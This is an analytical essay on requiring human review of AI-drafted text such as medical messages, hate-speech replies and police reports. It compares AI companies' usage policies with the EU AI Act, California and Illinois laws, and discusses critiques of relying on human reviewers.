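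The experiment would have to be fairly large. If 1 per cent of unreviewed messages were harmful and approval cut this to 0.5 per cent, each group would need about 4,700 messages for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If approval cut the share from 7 to 4.9 per cent, as in the earlier example with a detection rate of 30 per cent, about 2,000 messages per group would be enough. Someone who didn't know which messages had been approved would have to judge each one for harm. To measure later behaviour as well, the researchers would have to assign each recipient to only one group.

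A hospital couldn't reasonably send unchecked medical advice to half of its patients for such an experiment. It could use actors as patients, as Vedadi and colleagues did, and compare the messages that would have gone out. An NGO answering plain insults has more freedom, especially if a program blocks obvious abuse in both groups. The NGO should also include a group of replies that operators write without AI, as a baseline.

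## What AI companies and laws require of human reviewers

AI companies and legislators require human review in some settings, without waiting for an experiment of that kind. Their rules differ on who must review a text, and most don't specify what a review consists of. If a physician glances at the draft about stomach viruses for four seconds and presses "send", whether she has complied depends on whose rule applies to her.

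### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ask for

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the most detailed of the three companies' policies. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026. Its review rules cover advice to individuals and decisions about them in 11 areas, including medicine, law, insurance and employment. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the AI's recommendation before it reaches anyone who might rely on it, and must have the authority to change it. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. The reviewer remains responsible for the accuracy of the advice, and the recipient must be told that AI helped produce it.

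The draft about stomach viruses falls under these rules because it interprets a particular child's symptoms. A four-second review would hardly be meaningful, although Anthropic sets no minimum time. A tool that only lets its user send or discard a draft may also break the rules, since the user can't change the text. But a physician who read the whole draft carefully and still missed the ketoacidosis would have followed the procedure.

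General information needs no review. A customer can publish an explanation of how cataract surgery works, but must have a qualified person review the advice before telling a particular patient to stop using her eye drops. Certain decisions wholly in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, are also exempt. Some other uses are prohibited even with review. For example, Anthropic doesn't allow customers to use its models to suggest whom the police should arrest or charge.

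OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid building or offering a tool that gives others tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also forbid automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, such as medicine, housing and migration, without human review. OpenAI doesn't specify who should carry out that review, or whether the licensed professional has to read each piece of advice. A doctor who helped to design a tool and tested it on 200 questions, but never saw a patient's conversation, might count as appropriately involved. Neither rule requires customers to tell recipients about the AI, though OpenAI forbids deceit and any suggestion that the AI holds professional credentials.

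Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has the loosest requirements. It forbids automated decisions that materially harm someone's rights in high-risk areas "without human supervision", but the supervisor needs no particular qualification and could arguably check a sample of decisions afterwards instead of approving each one. Google has no general rule requiring people to disclose AI use, and only forbids them to claim, with intent to deceive, that a human alone created the content.

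None of the three companies lists replies to hate speech as a high-risk use. Until November 2026, an NGO might have needed to review these replies under Anthropic's rules, which treated automatically generated content for outside readers as high-risk. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that such content is no longer on the list. An NGO that uses Claude can now more easily send replies without human review, but Anthropic still requires chatbots and agents that communicate directly with the public to disclose that they are AI.

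Anthropic's policy also prohibits customers from creating fake personas or accounts to mislead people about where a message comes from. An NGO operator who posts Claude's drafts from a fake profile could break this rule even if she has checked every word. The policy makes an exception for clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction, but not for personal safety.

AI21, a smaller company, drew up a rule much better suited to public replies. Its *Responsible use* guidelines prohibit customers from automatically posting its models' output where more than 100 people could see it. A person must therefore check each tweet a Twitter bot writes, but the rule doesn't cover a bot built for seven colleagues.

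### How the companies check

Anthropic monitors the use of its products and can warn, restrict or suspend a customer it suspects of a violation. Rijo points out that this is a lower threshold for action than in the previous version of the policy, which referred to the company learning of a violation. Google uses both automated systems and human review, notifies confirmed violators and may restrict repeat offenders, according to a help page on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. OpenAI also monitors use, and both OpenAI and Google allow appeals.

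This kind of monitoring is better at finding prohibited requests than skipped reviews. An AI company can see that a hospital's software has requested 1,000 drafts, but it would normally have to ask the hospital what the physicians did with them, because that happened on the hospital's own system.

Developers can also avoid the need for a reviewer by changing what the tool offers. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *API usage policy*, the developer of a "longevity doctor" chatbot asked how a professional could review private messages as they appeared. The developer later reported that OpenAI's lawyers accepted the app on condition that it gave only general information and stored no personal data. The developer changed some of the marketing and didn't mention hiring a reviewer. This is one person's account, but it describes an obvious way around the rule, and possibly a good one if the tool does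 stick to general information.

### How OpenAI's rules changed

When OpenAI first let outside developers build on GPT-3 in 2020, its staff assessed every proposed application before the public could use it. They asked who would use it, how open-ended it was and how the developer would deal with misuse. The company listed a human in the loop, content filters and limits on length among the features that could make an application safer. In February 2021 it clarified that it didn't permit generators of tweets or Instagram posts.

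OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* required people who shared GPT-3's output, whatever its subject, to "manually review each generation before sharing", put their name or their company's on it, and make the AI's role impossible to miss. For books, OpenAI supplied a statement in which the author declared that they had reviewed, edited and revised the text and took ultimate responsibility for it.

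Human review could also make a doubtful use acceptable. In another forum thread, *Discrepency on Usage Guidelines*, a user asked why the guidelines encouraged AI-assisted articles but disapproved of AI-written video scripts. Someone apparently on OpenAI's staff replied that scripts were fine with a human in the loop.

OpenAI then moved from checking applications in advance to looking for misuse afterwards. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explains that the company ended its waiting list after becoming more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. The company also tested one of its safeguards, a limit on output length, and found that it had little effect on violations. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a similar test of human review. In November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register their applications.

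After that, mandatory review applied mainly to professional advice. In 2023, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, OpenAI restricted the use of ChatGPT for legal advice without review by a qualified person. A later version of the rule, quoted in the thread about the longevity doctor, required "review by a qualified professional" and disclosure of the AI's role and limitations.

By October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies had replaced "review" with "appropriate involvement", in the wording quoted in Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*. Some people mistook this for a new ban on medical and legal advice. PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded* describes archived pages from March 2025 with the same restriction. The change in wording matters more than the supposed ban because a professional can be involved in a service without reading what it sends.

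The rule on automation has become broader. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed in November 2025 covers high-stakes "decisions", while the current text covers "actions", including transactions and submissions. The new wording suits AI agents, which can fill in a form without anyone making what would normally be called a decision. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was this kind of submission, though it came from another company's model.

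Outside these areas, OpenAI now recommends human review instead of requiring it. Its *Safety best practices* advises developers to have a person check outputs wherever possible before anyone uses them.

### Europe's exemption for reviewed text

The European Union's AI Act gives publishers a reason to review AI-generated text even if no AI company requires it. Under Article 50(4), an organisation that uses AI to generate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is artificially generated. According to the law firm Morais Leitão, this duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The potential penalty is 3 per cent of turnover, according to the headline of PPC Land's *EU AI content rules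 force publishers to label*.

A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, explains how to comply. The European Commission has since confirmed the code as adequate. Signatories can therefore rely on it to demonstrate compliance, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026). Bristows' *The European Commission's Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* describes the exemption as one for "meaningful" human review. Regulated media organisations can generally rely on their existing editorial processes. Others must set up review and editorial control before publication and name someone to hold editorial responsibility.

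Opening a draft and publishing it unread would therefore probably not qualify. Editorial responsibility alone isn't enough either. A European newspaper that printed AI articles on public affairs without checking them, as the *Chicago Sun-Times* did with its reading list, would be responsible for them but would still have to label them.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether an unlabelled article should have had a label. AI providers must also make generated content detectable, a duty that Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* says applies from 2 December 2026. But Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* notes that robust marking methods remain limited, particularly for text. A suspicious regulator will often depend on the publisher's evidence of its own review.

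The labelling duty doesn't cover most sensitive text. A message to one patient isn't covered because it isn't published. The duty falls on what the Act calls deployers, and an angry bystander who uses a chatbot privately isn't one. An NGO's public reply to hate speech is a borderline case, because the NGO may want to comfort the target or persuade the attacker more than inform the public. If the duty applies, the NGO should be able to omit the label as long as the operator properly reviews the reply and the NGO accepts editorial responsibility for it.

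### Messages to patients in California

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, sets a similar rule for health care. Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must say that AI generated the message and explain how to contact a person, unless a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" it. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills.

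Sending an unread draft doesn't meet that condition, but reading it quickly might. The law sets no minimum time for the review, and it doesn't require providers to record the review or to have expertise in the subject beyond a licence. If the physicians tested by Biro and colleagues had been writing to real patients in California, the family of the child with ketoacidosis could have received the advice about stomach viruses without the warning that an unread message would have carried, because a licensed physician had read it.

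Lifting the label makes sense if review makes a draft about as reliable as a message the doctor wrote herself. If 7 per cent of drafts are harmful and physicians catch a third of them, about 47 of every 1,000 unlabelled messages are harmful, compared with 20 in the earlier example of unaided writing. A hospital with better drafts or better reviewers might send few enough harmful messages to justify the exemption, but AB 3030 doesn't require hospitals to check.

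Anthropic's contract requires disclosure for medical advice even after a qualified person has reviewed it, so a hospital that uses Claude may have to tell patients that it used AI when the state's law would not require it to.

### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois goes further and bans some uses of AI in therapy even with human review. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in effect since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect clients' emotions or communicate therapeutically with clients. AI may produce treatment plans and recommendations only if the professional reviews and approves them. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

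A service that worked like the Therabot trial, with software answering people and staff reading the conversations later, would probably be illegal in Illinois if it offered therapy. The law is less clear about whether a therapist may approve and send a comforting message drafted by AI. The Act lets therapists use AI for administrative and supplementary support, such as scheduling and keeping records, but its definitions of both exclude therapeutic communication. However, it also allows AI-drafted treatment plans once a therapist approves them, and a therapist who pastes a drafted message into an email could argue that she is communicating with the client herself.

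The Act doesn't define "review and approval" of the plans. A therapist who presses "approve" without reading a plan has approved it, but it would be hard to argue that she reviewed it. She also remains fully responsible for the AI's output, so she risks the consequences of any mistake she misses. The Act exempts peer support, so it doesn't cover volunteers like those on TalkLife, although some of them answer people in serious distress with far less training than a therapist has.

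### Police reports in California

California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires much more evidence of how a text was written. Police agencies must have a policy requiring every report written wholly or partly with AI to disclose this on each page and name the program. The officer who prepared the report must sign it to verify that she has reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings the AI drew on.

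An officer can still sign a report without reading it, as some lawyers have done with briefs. But she has then signed a specific false statement, and a defence lawyer can ask her about it in court. The saved draft also shows what she changed, which was impossible to see when Draft One discarded its originals.

An agency could use these records to estimate how often reviewers catch the AI's errors. A supervisor could compare a sample of first drafts with the recordings, mark the errors and count how many no longer appear in the final reports. SB 524 doesn't require this, and the recordings can't settle facts that the camera missed.

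| Rule | Who must review or be involved | Must people be told about the AI? | Is opening the draft and pressing "send" enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, high-risk advice | A qualified person, licensed where the law requires | Yes, even after review | No, the review must be meaningful |
| OpenAI, tools giving licensed advice | A licensed professional | Not under this rule | Unclear |
| Google, harmful automated decisions | Any human supervisor | No general duty | Possibly |
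| EU, Article 50(4) | Any reviewer, plus someone with editorial responsibility | Only if the exemption doesn't apply | Probably not |
| California, AB 3030 | A licensed or certified health care provider | Only if no provider has read and reviewed it | No, but quick reading may be |
| Illinois, therapy plans | A licensed professional | Not merely because AI drafted the plan | Probably not |
| California, SB 524 | The officer who prepared the report | Yes, on every page | No, she must also sign |

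None of these rules sets a minimum review time for each text or requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. An organisation can therefore comply fully even if its reviewers catch only 30 per cent of errors.

### The case against relying on the reviewer

Ben Green made a general argument against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded from research on human judgement that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable, because officials can point to the person in charge when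 somebody objects to the software.

Green was writing mainly about tools that score or classify people, and text is sometimes easier to review. For example, the emergency physicians who noticed the invented splint did what reviewers are supposed to do under an oversight policy. His point about legitimacy also depends on why an organisation considers its tool acceptable. The reassurance that a weak review gives does little damage if the drafts are already less harmful than what people would write alone. But an organisation that accepts the drafts only because a reviewer is supposed to catch most of the errors needs evidence that she does.

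Green proposes requiring that evidence in advance. A government agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show that the proposed oversight works, and the public could then examine and approve the plan. A hospital could adapt the first step by testing its physicians on planted errors before it introduces the software.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on a human operator who had limited control over it. The operator then protects the system and its makers from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off, so the pilots had to take over in a confusing situation at short notice. Public accounts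 focused more on their mistakes than on how automation had shaped their job.

A physician who approves a bad draft could be in much the same position. The hospital chose the software and decided how many messages she must answer in an hour, and another company built the model, but her name is on the reply. AI companies' contracts also shift responsibility to their customers. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) made the customer "solely responsible" for its use of the output and for checking it, with human review "as appropriate". Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use such terms to protect themselves from claims.

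### Why a named reviewer may still be worth having

Defenders of these rules can reply that someone who will answer for a text has a reason to read it. The strength of that reason depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of facing it. In the example of the reviewer's bonus, when 1 per cent of drafts were harmful, checking was worth her effort only if more than £40 depended on getting the message right. If one harmful message in 100 leads to a penalty, the penalty has to exceed £4,000. If a better model then reduces the share of harmful drafts to 0.1 per cent, it has to exceed £40,000. Liability therefore has the same problem as bonuses, because the sum needed rises as harmful drafts become rarer. The threat of heavy penalties also didn't stop some lawyers from citing invented cases in court filings.

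Liability also matters to people who have already been hurt. A patient who follows dangerous advice needs someone who is obliged to explain what happened and, if the law allows, pay compensation. If nobody had approved the message, the hospital might blame the software company, which could cite its contract. A physician's approval makes it harder for everyone to deny responsibility.

This argument is strongest for a professional who controls her own work, such as a lawyer who has a legal database and can refuse a rushed brief. It is much weaker for an employee who must clear 60 drafts an hour. Penalising her won't give her time to look up a figure, and she may protect herself by discarding useful drafts or adding warnings to every reply.

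The injured person can be compensated without the reviewer paying all the damages. Employers are often liable for their employees' negligence at work, and Article 50(4) allows an organisation to hold editorial responsibility for a text. Holding the organisation responsible puts some of the pressure on the people who choose the software and set the workload. It would also suit counterspeech, where the operator uses a fake profile and anyone harmed by a reply doesn't know whom to complain to. If an NGO acknowledged its replies when challenged, it could answer complaints without exposing the operator who approved the replies.
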